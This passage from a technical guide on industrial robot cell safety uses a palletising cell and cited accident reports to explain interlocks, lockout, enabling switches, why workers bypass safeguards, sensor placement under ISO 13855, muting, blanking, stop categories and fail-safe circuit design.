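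An interlocked gate could not have prevented this mistake by itself, because the switch detects the position of the gate, not whether anyone is inside. If two workers enter and one leaves and closes the gate, the circuit is in the same state as if the cell were empty. One of the Japanese workers in the early accident reports died in much the same way about four decades earlier, when a colleague started a welding robot without knowing he was there.

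A restart interlock is not enough either. It prevents the greater danger of the robot starting as soon as the gate closes, but whoever presses the restart button still decides whether it is safe to start. At Ottogi SF, the person who pressed it was wrong about where his colleague was.

### Keeping the robot stopped while someone is inside

The best solution is to remove the need for anyone to go in. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/DIS 12895, 2025), a draft standard on people who enter guarded spaces, covers smaller openings and the removal of places where a person could remain undetected. In the palletising cell, the integrator could fit a hatch above the spot where sacks jam, large enough for a worker's arms but too small for their body. Nobody could then be shut in while clearing a jam, but the hatch would still need an interlock because hands could reach the conveyor.

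Where people do have to go in, a reset button outside the cell, placed so that the person pressing it can see the whole cell, works well if the machinery is low. The button must be out of reach of anyone inside. In the palletising cell, however, a finished stack of sacks could hide someone kneeling behind it.

Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes putting a second reset button inside cells where workers cannot see the whole area from outside. A worker presses it to confirm that nobody is in the hidden area, then leaves, closes the gate and presses the outer button within a set time. The time limit must be long enough for the worker to walk out, but short enough that somebody else is unlikely to slip in. At Ottogi SF, such a button behind the pallet would have taken the first worker to where he could see his colleague, but it would not have helped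 if he had pressed it before his colleague moved there.

Sensors inside the cell, such as scanners or pressure mats, can prevent a reset while they detect someone. They do not depend on anyone's memory, but they must cover every place where a person could stand, and a pallet full of sacks can block a scanner as easily as it blocks a person's view. The draft also includes obstacles that keep people from standing in places the sensors do not cover.

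Personnel keys solve the problem differently, by letting each person who carries one prevent the robot from restarting. If both workers at Ottogi SF had carried a key, the first could not have started the robot after returning only his own, whatever he believed.

The corresponding measure for repairs is lockout. In the palletising cell, a worker would switch off the main power and put a personal padlock on the switch. They would close and lock the compressed-air valve, then try to start the robot to check that it stays off. Each person who joins the job adds their own padlock, and nobody removes anyone else's.

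Cutting the power does not remove all the energy. ISO 14118 (ISO, 2017), the standard on unexpected start-up, also covers stored energy, for instance from gravity or compressed springs, and outside influences such as wind. A raised robot arm can drop if its brakes fail or somebody releases them, so the worker has to lower or support it before starting work.

최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reports that the labour ministry found nobody had applied lockout or warning tags at Ottogi SF, and that the man's usual job was driving a forklift truck, which was unrelated to robot maintenance. Padlocks and keys protect only people who know they have to take one, so an employer who sends someone from another job into a cell has to make sure that person has a lock or key before going in.

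Personal locks and keys are the most dependable of these measures when two or more people are inside, because they still work when one person is mistaken about where another is. They also take time. If locking out and restarting a robot takes ten minutes and looking at a sensor takes one, workers will be tempted to skip the lockout. Integrators can reduce the temptation by putting the power switch and the air valve beside the gate.

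### Working with the power on

Lockout cannot protect people during teaching and some fault-finding, because these jobs need the power on. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which draws on an OSHA record, describes a US accident during such work on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee had adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots and asked the operator to restart them so that he could check the repair. He watched two complete cycles. During the third he stepped into the area of one robot, which came down and struck his head, killing him.

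A reset with a full view would not have saved him, because the operator restarted the robots at his request. He needed a way to watch them from outside their reach, or a mode in which they moved slowly and only while he allowed it.

Robots have a manual mode for work inside the cell. An older *Product Manual* from the robot maker ABB describes a selector switch that limits the speed to 250 millimetres per second. In this mode, a program starts only from the teach pendant, the programmer's portable control unit, and only while the programmer holds down an enabling switch. Opening the gate stops the robot only in automatic mode, so the programmer can work with the gate open.

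The low speed gives people time to react. If someone takes half a second to notice that the arm is moving the wrong way, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres at 250 millimetres per second, but a metre at a production speed of two metres per second. A large robot moving at the lower speed is still strong enough to crush a person against a fence post, so the programmer needs room to step back.

Programmers sometimes need to run a robot faster, because a program that runs correctly in slow motion can behave differently at full speed. Universal Robots' *Three Position* page describes a setting that lets the company's robots exceed 250 millimetres per second in manual mode. The setting is available only if the robot has a three-position enabling switch, and the lower limit returns if the switch is not used for five minutes.

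People outside the cell must not be able to move the robot during this work. OSHA says the person teaching the robot must have control of both the robot and the associated equipment. It warns that people can activate the wrong function by mistake in large, complex systems. In the palletising cell, for instance, a colleague at the main panel should not be able to start the conveyor while the programmer is leaning over it.

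### Why the enabling switch has three positions

An ordinary push button would seem sufficient, since the robot could move while the programmer pressed it and stop when they let go. But IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that a startled person may either let go or grip harder, and nobody can predict which. With an ordinary button, a person who gripped harder would keep the robot moving towards them. The enabling switch therefore has a further off position:

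| Position | Grip | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released | Cannot move |
| 2 | Pressed lightly | Can move on command |
| 3 | Squeezed hard | Cannot move |

In its *Enable Switch* instructions, the robot maker Epson labels the third position "panic." When a frightened person relaxes their grip, the switch passes back through the middle position, but the contact stays off until they release the switch fully and press it again. Otherwise the robot could start moving again as they let go.

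The enabling switch replaces the protection of the closed gate, so it has to be about as reliable as the gate interlock. IDEC gives performance level d as the normal requirement for industrial robots, and designers meet it with duplicate contacts and a safety controller. However good its electronics, the switch protects its holder only if the holder notices the danger, and it does not respond to a colleague on the other side of the arm. If two people have to be inside, each should have an enabling switch, and the robot should move only while both switches are in the middle position.

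### How often people bypass safeguards

All these measures fail if people disable them. ISO 14119 uses "defeat" for foreseeable actions, by hand or with readily available objects, that disable or bypass an interlock. The standard focuses on what an ordinary worker might do to finish a job and excludes sophisticated sabotage.

The best-known figures on bypassing come from a German study by the HVBG, then the federation of statutory accident insurers for industry. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, partly because accident insurers had no reliable estimate of how common bypassing was.

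*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on 940 completed questionnaires from experts such as labour inspectors and company safety engineers. On average, these experts estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, which add up to the often-quoted 37%.

The figure is an expert estimate for machines in metalworking firms, not a count of defeated safeguards on robots. The experts had attended or taught at training centres, or inspected factories. Their estimate could be too high if they remembered bad cases more easily than ordinary ones, or too low because workers have good reason to hide a defeated interlock from an inspector. It shows that the experts considered bypassing common, but an assessor cannot use it as the probability that a particular robot's gate has a defeated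 switch.

Later accounts have also changed what the number refers to. According to the press release on DGUV's website, bypassing affects at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines, but the questionnaire was about protective devices. The two percentages can differ because one machine may have several devices. If ten machines had four guards each and people defeated one guard on every machine, 25% of the devices but 100% of the machines would be affected.

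The detailed part of the study covered 202 cases in which inspectors had already found tampering, so it can't be used to estimate how common tampering is, but it is good evidence of why people do it. According to DGUV, the great majority of the machines were recent and had the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. Tampering was therefore not limited to old machines that predated modern safety rules. Some suppliers had explained how to bypass the safeguards and provided the tools.

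A British study reached similar conclusions with a smaller sample. The Health and Safety Laboratory spent two years investigating computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools for the national safety regulator. A summary, *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating interlocks as normal. Some operators thought the guards were there to protect manufacturers from legal claims rather than to protect workers. The research was qualitative and covered only small and medium-sized companies, so it cannot show how common bypassing is in British industry.

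### Why people bypass safeguards

Both studies found that people usually bypass safeguards to get their work done. When experts in the German survey named the work that made tampering necessary, they mentioned one kind of troubleshooting most often, 423 times. They mentioned setting 372 times, tool changes 279 times and automatic operation 143 times. Poor visibility was a major reason in both countries, since a guard often blocks the operator's view of the part being made. The British summary also mentions unusually shaped parts that did not fit with the guard closed.

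In some of the German cases, workers could not do the maintenance without bypassing a safeguard. A rule against bypassing would be useless there, because following it would mean leaving the machine broken.

More often the safe way is possible but slower. Suppose using the gate adds two minutes to each jam in the palletising cell, because the worker has to wait for the lock, walk to the reset button and restart the line. With three jams per shift and 220 shifts a year, a worker who bypasses the gate saves 22 hours a year. The saving is obvious every time, and Lüken and colleagues found that in many cases the employer tolerated the practice, so there was no penalty to offset the saving.

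The danger is much less obvious. Suppose one bypassed entry in 10,000 leads to an injury. The same worker, making 660 entries a year, would have a 6% chance of injury each year, so most years would pass without an accident and the shortcut would seem safe. Over ten years, the chance would be about 48%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the finding that operators rated the danger of a bypassed machine much lower than inspectors did.

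Annex G of ISO 14119 covers the motivation to defeat interlocks, and researchers have since developed a more detailed tool based on the standard. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how safety practitioners in four companies tried it. For each task, they marked whether each of 72 possible incentives had a slight or significant effect, which gave a probability of bypassing rated as low, moderate, significant or high.

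The practitioners assessed 46 combinations of task and safeguard, and seven received a high rating. One of these was teaching a robot in its cell, for which they identified 16 incentives to bypass the safeguard. For example, the safeguard slowed the work, people could easily disable it, and managers tolerated or ignored bypassing. On one conveyor, clearing jams was rated high, but weekly cleaning and preventive maintenance were rated only moderate, although the same interlock protected all three tasks. A single rating for the whole conveyor would have missed this difference.

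The levels are the practitioners' judgements, not observations of how often people bypassed anything. The paper acknowledges that such ratings can be subjective and recommends including the operators, who know which steps are irritating. The tool is therefore more useful for deciding which task to improve first than for predicting accidents.

### Making the safe way the easy way

In *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012), Ralf Apfeld, who co-wrote the German study, says manufacturers should first design machines so that people have as little reason as possible to bypass the safeguards. They should then make bypassing difficult, for example with coded switches, and lastly have the control system check for signs of it. Apfeld argues that the law already requires manufacturers to consider the problem, because defeating a safeguard that obstructs the work is a foreseeable misuse.

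The first principle often requires an additional operating mode. If a technician needs to watch the gripper close, a slow mode with an enabling switch lets them do so without disabling the gate interlock. Better visibility can also help. The British summary suggests scratch-resistant guards and cameras that show the work from inside the cell. In the palletising cell, a window beside the conveyor might let workers see where a sack is stuck without entering. The integrator could also put the reset button next to the gate, if the view from there is good enough, so that workers do not have to walk round the cell after every jam.

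Workers in Germany have a legal duty to use safeguards as intended, and enforcing that duty matters. Apfeld found that bypassing also occurs on machines that have a safe way of doing the job, and he wants employers to train workers and penalise abuse. But he attributes most of these cases to safeguards that restrict the view or slow the work, which discipline cannot correct. Supervisors who have to meet production targets also have a reason to ignore bypassing.

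Obstruction alone has a similar weakness. A highly coded switch is harder to defeat than an uncoded one, but it does not make the task any quicker. The British researchers found that some people removed the guarding altogether, which coding cannot prevent. IDEC likewise recommends better design first, then measures on the switch where the incentive to defeat it is difficult to eliminate.

Checks by the control system can reveal problems that the designers missed. In the palletising cell, the conveyor's sensors could count jams and the gate switch could count openings. If the sensors record three jams in a shift but the switch records no openings, somebody is probably reaching the sacks another way, or the switch no longer responds to the gate. The employer should stop the robot, restore the safeguard and, if the crew avoided the gate, ask them why.

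## Detecting people and placing the sensor

The palletising cell's loading opening has no gate, so the integrator has to choose a sensor for the opening and work out how far from the robot to place it. Even a perfect sensor detects people too late if it is too close to the robot.

### How the devices detect people

A light curtain sends a row of parallel infrared beams from one post to another, and the robot stops when something interrupts a beam. The curtain's resolution is the diameter of the thinnest rod it can reliably detect. A resolution of 14 millimetres is fine enough to detect a finger, and 30 millimetres is fine enough for a hand. The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* describes a worker who lost an index finger in March 2021 at a loading station without a light curtain. A curtain there would need the finer resolution. A curtain monitors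 only the plane between its posts, so it no longer detects a person who has walked all the way through.

A laser scanner sends out pulses of light from a rotating mirror and measures how long each takes to return. Light takes about 6.7 billionths of a second to travel to an object one metre away and back. The scanner stops the robot if it detects an object inside a zone the integrator drew on a floor plan. Scanners usually cover a flat layer at about shin height, so they can detect someone standing still. They miss people behind a stack of sacks or standing on a pallet above the layer.

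In a common type of pressure mat, a person's weight pushes two conducting layers together. Dust and glare do not affect it, but it detects only people who step on it. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a Michigan accident investigation, describes a moulding machine with an interlocked gate and a mat in the moulding area. In January 2001 a worker climbed another side of the machine, apparently to look for tools. While on top of a guard about 4.6 metres above the floor, he put his head in the path of the robot that unloaded the machine. The company had told staff to stay away from that side but had not put a safeguard there.

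Safety-rated cameras can monitor a volume instead of a flat layer. A stereo system calculates distance from the differences between images from two lenses. It needs adequate light and contrast, and it cannot detect anything hidden behind another object. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the example of a camera above a robot that monitors a cylindrical zone around the robot. The integrator has to add a cone-shaped zone between the cylinder and the camera, because a large object in that space could block the camera's view of a person underneath.

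Radar sends out radio waves and detects movement from changes in the echo. Some safety radars can detect the small chest movements of a person who is otherwise still. Radio waves pass through dust and thin plastic, which makes radar useful in a cement plant, but also means it can detect movement behind a thin partition. Radar locates people less precisely than a scanner does, and metal can block it. ISO names light curtains, scanners and two kinds of camera, but not radar, in the scope of ISO 13855, the standard on placing safeguards.

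### What makes a sensor safety-rated

An ordinary photocell can also detect a person, but it may not be fail-safe. If its output sticks in the "clear" state, the robot keeps running even when someone walks in.

A safety-rated light curtain typically has two outputs, and the robot may run only while both are on. The curtain repeatedly tests each output by switching it off too briefly to stop the robot. If one output fails to switch off, the curtain switches off the other and keeps it off. Safety scanners also check their windows for dirt. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these scanners lists single electrical faults that makers must consider.

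*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell in which a humanoid robot picks up small cubes. A certified light curtain guards the cell's open side. An onboard laser sensor also stops the robot near obstacles, but the team left this stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level, how many of its own faults it detects, or whether it is independent of the other controls. The onboard sensor may well prevent collisions, but an integrator could not use it to justify omitting the curtain.

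### Sensors that run the process

In the reflector accident that OSHA describes, the robot's program was waiting for a signal from a photobeam, so cleaning the reflector set the robot moving. The sensor worked as its designers intended, since it was there to signal the program rather than to protect people.

A process sensor gives the program information about the work, such as whether a box has arrived, and a change in its signal can start a movement. A protective sensor normally permits movement but doesn't start it. When its beams clear after a trip, the robot stays stopped until someone resets it. ISO 13855 has separate rules for light curtains that also start the next machine cycle.

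A process sensor cannot distinguish a person from a workpiece. NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* describes a death at a Nebraska meat-packing plant in June 1999. A 23-year-old worker stepped onto a conveyor, apparently to watch a mechanic repair another nearby. His foot interrupted a beam meant to detect boxes, and a robotic platform weighing about 136 kilograms came down to collect a box and struck his head. The mechanic had switched off the conveyor he was repairing, but the light sensor and the platform still had power.

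A palletiser accident in Florida in July 2014 involved both protective sensors and a sensor that controlled the machine. According to the US Department of Labor's *Temporary worker suffers permanent disability after packaging machine crushes him*, the employer allowed workers to enter the safety cage and bypass two photo-eyes that served as safeguards. A temporary worker, 12 days into the job, freed a jammed pallet and unknowingly activated a third photo-eye, which controlled the elevator. The machine trapped him between the elevator and the conveyor.

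Some vehicles use a single sensor in both ways. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a driverless forklift that stopped when it detected an obstruction and drove on by itself once the obstruction was gone. The manufacturer instructed users to press the emergency stop before removing anything. In 2015, a worker under the raised forks and outside the sensor's path apparently pulled away a piece of plastic without pressing the stop, and the forks came down on him.

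For every process sensor in a cell, the assessor should ask what the robot would do if a person changed the signal by standing in the beam, clearing a jam or wiping a lens. People also enter cells to fix or clean the sensors. In June 2016 a robot in Alabama crushed a 20-year-old worker after she and three colleagues had entered its cell to clear a sensor fault, as The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports. In the palletising cell, the integrator could mount the sack sensor's lens and reflector at the fence so that workers can clean them from outside.

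### Deriving the separation distance

A protective sensor must be far enough away for the robot to stop before the person arrives. Suppose someone walks through a light curtain with one hand stretched out. The fingertips pass between two beams before a thicker part of the hand interrupts one. Call the distance they have travelled by then C. The robot needs a further time T to stop, during which the person continues at speed K and covers K × T. The separation distance S is the sum:

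S = K × T + C

ISO 13855 sets the approach speed K at 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for walking. These speeds come partly from old studies, mainly at machines such as presses. DGUV reports that a newer test, in which 20 people did assembly work beside a virtual robot, confirmed both values. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at four metres per second would cover 1.6 metres in 0.40 seconds, so the ordinary calculation does not protect people who might run through an opening.

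T is the time from when the sensor trips until the hazard has ended. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* divides it into the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time, and an allowance for tolerances. If the integrator measures the total instead, the highest of ten measurements counts, because an average would be too short for about half of the stops.

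For curtains with a resolution d of up to 40 millimetres, C = 8(d − 14), with both values in millimetres. At a resolution of 14 millimetres, C is zero because the curtain detects a fingertip. Each additional millimetre of d adds eight millimetres to C, because the hand tapers and can reach further through the curtain before being detected.

### What changed in ISO 13855:2024

The current edition appeared on 21 November 2024. According to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), the standard goes back to a European one of 1998 and had last changed in 2010. The new edition writes the formula as:

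S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub>, the reaching distance, replaces C. It is the farthest a person can reach through, over or under the detection zone before the sensor trips. Z is an extra allowance for application-specific factors, such as errors in a scanner's measurements or the weakening brakes of a vehicle that carries the hazard towards people. A fixed light curtain does not measure position, so Z can be zero in the palletising cell.

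For a resolution d between 40 and 55 millimetres, the new edition also calculates the reach through the zone more precisely, as 12(d − 40) + 208 millimetres. Above 55 millimetres an entire arm may get through undetected, so the allowance rises to 850 millimetres. In DGUV's example of a camera above a robot, with a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, improving the resolution from 200 to 70 millimetres shortens the separation distance only from 1,580 to 1,450 millimetres, but improving it to 55 millimetres shortens the distance to 973 millimetres.

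### The distance at the loading opening

Suppose the integrator chooses a light curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres for the loading opening. The reaching distance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. The curtain and the safety controller take 0.07 seconds to respond, the arm takes 0.30 seconds to stop, and the tolerance allowance is 0.03 seconds, so T is 0.40 seconds.

The calculation starts with the speed of a hand:

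S = 2,000 × 0.40 + 128 = 928 mm

If the result is more than 500 millimetres, the standard allows the walking speed instead, since a person that far away has to move their whole body as well as an arm:

S = 1,600 × 0.40 + 128 = 768 mm

The second result is 768 millimetres, which is above the required minimum of 500. The integrator must therefore place the curtain at least that far from the nearest point that the arm, the gripper or a sack can reach, including any movement while the robot is stopping.

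A coarser sensor would need more floor space. With the same stopping time and no other allowances, the distances would be:

| Resolution | Reach before detection | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | 0 mm | 640 mm |
| 30 mm | 128 mm | 768 mm |
| 40 mm | 208 mm | 848 mm |
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 1,028 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,490 mm |

After some years, worn brakes add 0.1 seconds to the stopping time. The required distance rises to 1,600 × 0.50 + 128 = 928 millimetres, but the curtain is still at 768. A person walking in could now reach the arm 0.1 seconds before it stops. A worker who tests the curtain with a rod every morning would find no fault, because the curtain still trips and the robot still stops.

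The employer can detect the problem only by measuring the stopping time again, and should do so regularly and after any change that could affect braking, such as a heavier gripper or a faster program. If the time has increased, the employer can replace the brakes, slow the robot or move the curtain farther away. An integrator with enough space could initially install the curtain 928 millimetres from the hazard, which would allow for a tenth of a second of extra stopping time as the brakes wear.

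### Reaching over, crawling under and standing behind

The distance of 768 millimetres assumes that nobody can reach over the curtain. According to DGUV, a person can reach up to 250 millimetres over a detection zone whose upper edge is 2.2 metres above the floor, depending on the height of the hazard. This exceeds the 128 millimetres allowed for reaching through, so a curtain that ended at 2.2 metres with nothing above it could need a distance of 640 + 250 = 890 millimetres. A fixed panel above the curtain would prevent people from reaching over.

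People can also crawl under a detection zone. DGUV describes a test with 43 school pupils aged 14 or over, the youngest people the standard covers. Of these, 41 crawled under an invisible detection zone 300 millimetres above the floor. At 250 millimetres, 30 of the 41 still succeeded, but at 200 millimetres only one did. The test didn't measure whether workers would try this, but it supports the stricter rule in the standard's new edition, which sets a limit of 200 millimetres for devices that only have to detect a whole body and allows 300 only if the risk assessment justifies it. The 2010 edition simply allowed 300.

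A person who has passed through the curtain may stop before reaching the robot. A gap of 768 millimetres is deep enough to stand in, and a robot that stops more slowly needs a deeper one. Because the person no longer blocks the curtain, a colleague could reset the cell while they are still inside. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a death of this kind in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean another sensor, but a coworker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel.

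ISO 13855 requires measures against a reset wherever a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space. If a laser scanner behind a light curtain only blocks the reset, the standard's separation distances do not apply to the scanner, because the robot has already stopped.

### Muting

Suppose the company installs a conveyor that carries full pallets out through the loading opening, so the driver no longer has to go in. Every pallet would interrupt the light curtain and stop the robot. The usual solution is muting, in which the control system automatically ignores the curtain while a pallet passes.

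The system must recognise a pallet, which it can do with two photocells whose beams cross on the robot's side of the curtain. An outgoing pallet is wide enough to interrupt both beams almost simultaneously, which mutes the curtain. A person coming in reaches the curtain before the point where one body could interrupt both beams, so the robot stops. The photocells may be ordinary process sensors, since one faulty photocell cannot produce the two nearly simultaneous signals that muting requires.

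Muting should end as soon as the pallet has passed. A pallet 1.2 metres long on a conveyor moving at 0.2 metres per second takes six seconds to pass, so the integrator might limit muting to eight seconds. If the pallet gets stuck, the robot stops when that limit is reached.

A person can still slip in beside a pallet while the curtain is muted. At walking speed they would cover the 768 millimetres to the robot in about half a second. The integrator can make the gaps on either side too narrow for anyone to get through, but a moving pallet could then crush someone against the post. Hinged flaps with switches can fill the gaps and stop the conveyor if a person pushes against them. A person could also step over an empty pallet, which is only about 15 centimetres high, so the system should mute only the beams that the load blocks.

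Workers can also misuse muting by taping cardboard in front of both photocells. The control system can't distinguish the cardboard from a pallet, which is another reason for the time limit. When a pallet gets stuck in the curtain, workers need an override to move it out. The override should work only while someone holds it down and can see the opening. If it stays on after they let go, workers can easily use it to run the cell without the curtain.

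### Blanking

Blanking deactivates particular beams of a light curtain. If the frame of the new conveyor permanently blocks the lowest beams, the integrator can use fixed blanking on them. A well-designed curtain also checks that the frame is still there and stops the robot if someone removes it. If the frame does not fill the whole width of the opening, a person could reach through the blanked beams beside it, so a metal plate has to close that gap.

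Floating blanking allows one or more beams to be interrupted anywhere along the curtain's height without triggering a stop, for example because a workpiece moves up and down in it. This makes the resolution coarser. Suppose the 30-millimetre curtain has beams 10 millimetres wide, with their centres 20 millimetres apart. If any one beam can be ignored, the resolution becomes 50 millimetres. The reaching distance rises to 12 × (50 − 40) + 208 = 328 millimetres and the separation distance to 968 millimetres. If a technician turns on floating blanking to prevent a nuisance stop but doesn't move the curtain, it will be 200 millimetres too close to the hazard.

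### Reflections, dust and nuisance trips

A shiny surface beside a light curtain can reflect light around a person's hand to the receiver, so the curtain does not trip. The self-tests cannot detect this because every component is working. Installers have to keep shiny surfaces far enough from the beams and move a test rod through the whole opening, especially near polished posts and stretch-wrapped pallets. A strong reflector near a scanner's zone, such as reflective tape on a post, can distort the measured distance. The Z term in the new formula allows for this error.

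Dust usually causes the opposite error. It blocks the beams or looks like an object to a scanner, and the robot stops although nobody is there. These nuisance trips are safe, but they give workers a reason to bypass the sensor. A scanner can filter out many of them by stopping the robot only after detecting an object in several successive scans. If each scan takes 0.04 seconds, every additional one increases the separation distance by 1,600 × 0.04 = 64 millimetres, so changing the filter means recalculating the distance.

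People also cause nuisance trips when they walk too close to a zone they cannot see. In DGUV's test, a warning zone in front of the protective zone reduced these trips. Floor markings alone did not help people judge where the zone's boundary was above floor level. A spherical zone caused fewer trips than a box-shaped one, partly because it had no corners sticking out into the space where people walked.

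The best remedy for these trips depends on their cause. If torn sacks fill the palletising cell with dust, better extraction would reduce the trips without slowing the sensor. If the driver keeps brushing the edge of a scanner's zone on the way past, moving the walkway would be better than shrinking the zone.

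## Stopping the robot and making its failures safe

The position of the palletising cell's light curtain depends on the arm stopping within 0.30 seconds. The arm must do this even if a contact in the stopping circuit sticks. Once stopped, it must not sink onto anyone or drop its sack.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. The definitions below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*

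| Stop category | Power to the motors | Usual purpose on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Emergency stop or protective stop |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then cut | Emergency stop or protective stop |
| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | Normal stop; protective stop only with monitoring |

In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power and the brakes stop the arm. The joints may slow at different rates, so the gripper can leave its programmed path and hit nearby equipment, such as a conveyor. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path, which is gentler on the brakes and the load. However, the motor drives have to keep working until the arm has stopped, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set time, even if the arm is still moving.

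Suppose the palletising arm moves at two metres per second and normally stops in 0.30 seconds, after travelling 30 centimetres. If a drive fault keeps it at full speed until the timer cuts the power at 0.35 seconds, the arm travels 70 centimetres before the brakes begin to act. If the integrator wants the separation distance to cover this fault, they must add the braking time to the 0.35 seconds and recalculate the distance, or choose category 0.

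An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions in every mode, as JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* explains to users of its motors. Whoever presses the button may not know what has gone wrong, so leaving the motors powered would be unwise. The risk assessment determines which of the two categories to use. On one ABB controller, the protective-stop inputs, to which integrators connect light curtains and similar devices, also trigger a category 0 or 1 stop, according to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

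Category 2 suits normal pauses, such as when the palletising arm waits for the next sack. It can also protect people if a safety function monitors the standstill and cuts the power as soon as the arm moves. OSHA notes that keeping the power on allows a quicker restart and reduces wear on the switching hardware. The robot may then resume without a reset only if sensors have confirmed that nobody is left in the space.

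### Brakes, gravity and the gripper

On a typical industrial robot, brakes in the joints hold the arm up when the power is off. Springs press the brakes shut and electromagnets hold them open while the robot runs, so a power failure applies the brakes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 newly requires the robot to stay in a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly covers gravity and stored energy.

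A worn brake can go unnoticed for a long time, because the motors support the arm whenever they have power. The controller can test for wear by applying a brake and then driving the motor against it with slightly more force than the heaviest load would exert. If the joint moves, the brake is too weak.

According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the IFA guide to ISO 13849-1, motors usually do not count as part of the safety system, because a motor without power is harmless. Axes that carry a weight are an exception and may need an additional mechanical brake or, on a hydraulic cylinder, a valve that keeps the oil from flowing back. Designers can specify separate safety functions for when power is available and when it is not. The function for when power is unavailable may need only a lower performance level, because power failures are rare.

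Capacitors and pressurised cylinders can also hold energy after the power is off. On a hydraulic robot, a burst or leaking line can release the pressure that holds the arm up.

The gripper has to hold its load during the stop as well as after it. If a robot lowering a 20-kilogram sack at two metres per second stops in 0.30 seconds, the force needed to hold the sack rises from about 196 newtons to 330. A gripper that can only just lift the sack would drop it in a protective stop.

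During a power failure, a suction gripper loses its pump. A non-return valve can trap the vacuum, but air still leaks in through the sack. Suppose the vacuum starts at 60 kilopascals, holding the sack takes 30, and the leak reduces the vacuum by 2 kilopascals per second. The sack falls after 15 seconds, about when a worker might arrive to see what has happened. A jaw gripper closed by a spring keeps its hold without power, but it would also keep hold of a trapped hand, so it needs a manual release.

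Valves in the air or oil supply can stick if they rarely move, so a valve that operates only in emergencies may fail when it is first needed. Hauke and colleagues explain that seals can swell and fine dirt can settle in the gaps. They recommend strong return springs and regular switching, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

### Making the circuit fail towards a stop

In the simplest circuit for the gate, current flows through the gate switch to the coil of a contactor, an electrically operated switch that connects power to the robot's motors. The current holds the contactor closed. When the gate opens, the current stops and a spring opens the contactor. A broken wire or a dead power supply also stops the robot, because the robot needs this current to run. But if a surge welds the contactor's contacts together, the motors stay powered when the gate opens.

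A second contactor in series gives the circuit two channels. If one contactor welds, the other still cuts the power. But the robot stops as usual, so nobody notices the weld, and the cell now depends on a single contactor.

Designers therefore monitor both contactors. Each has a small extra contact, rigidly linked to the main contacts, that can close only when the main contacts are open. After every stop, the controller checks these extra contacts and prevents a restart if one has not closed. This detects the first weld, but only when the contactor is next supposed to open, so a weld can go undetected for a year if nobody opens the gate in that time.

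The gate switch can have two contacts as well. The controller compares their signals and stops the robot if they disagree, so it detects a stuck contact or a short circuit in one channel. The comparison can't detect a fault that makes both signals wrong in the same way. For example, if the metal tongue breaks off the gate and stays in the switch, both contacts stay closed when the gate opens.

Connecting several gates in series can also hide a fault. Suppose one contact at gate A is stuck closed. When a worker opens gate A, only one of the two channels opens, so the controller blocks the reset. If someone then opens gate B, both channels open. After both gates close again, the signals look normal and the controller may accept a reset, although the contact at gate A is still stuck. Hauke and colleagues therefore rate such circuits lower for detecting their own faults.

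Two channels also offer little protection against failures with a shared cause. One surge can weld both contactors, and water in a cabinet can damage both sets of wiring. Separate cable routes and different technologies in the two channels help, but even different controllers can fail together if they share a power supply and its voltage rises too high.

Programmable controllers also need a watchdog, because a program can freeze with its outputs still on. A watchdog is a timer that the program must reset at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and cuts the power. Hauke and colleagues say the watchdog should normally be separate from the channel it monitors, since a timer in the same chip could fail along with the program.

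The same principle applies to network connections, where the robot stops if messages stop arriving. In the Siemens test cell with the humanoid robot, the safety controller sent messages by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message and checks it for errors. Messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog allowed up to 192. Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

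Those trials show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to show how reliable it is. A stop that failed one time in five would still pass 12 trials in a row about 7% of the time. At walking speed, the 192-millisecond wait also adds 307 millimetres to the separation distance, so the robot needs more floor space. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more unnecessary stops when the radio link was slow.

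A watchdog cannot detect a program that sends wrong messages on time, and none of these measures detects an error in the specification. Suppose the integrator forgot to include the conveyor in the gate's safety function. When the gate opens, the two signals match, both contactors open and the watchdog receives its pulses, but the conveyor keeps running and can still draw in a worker's hand.

### What determines the performance level

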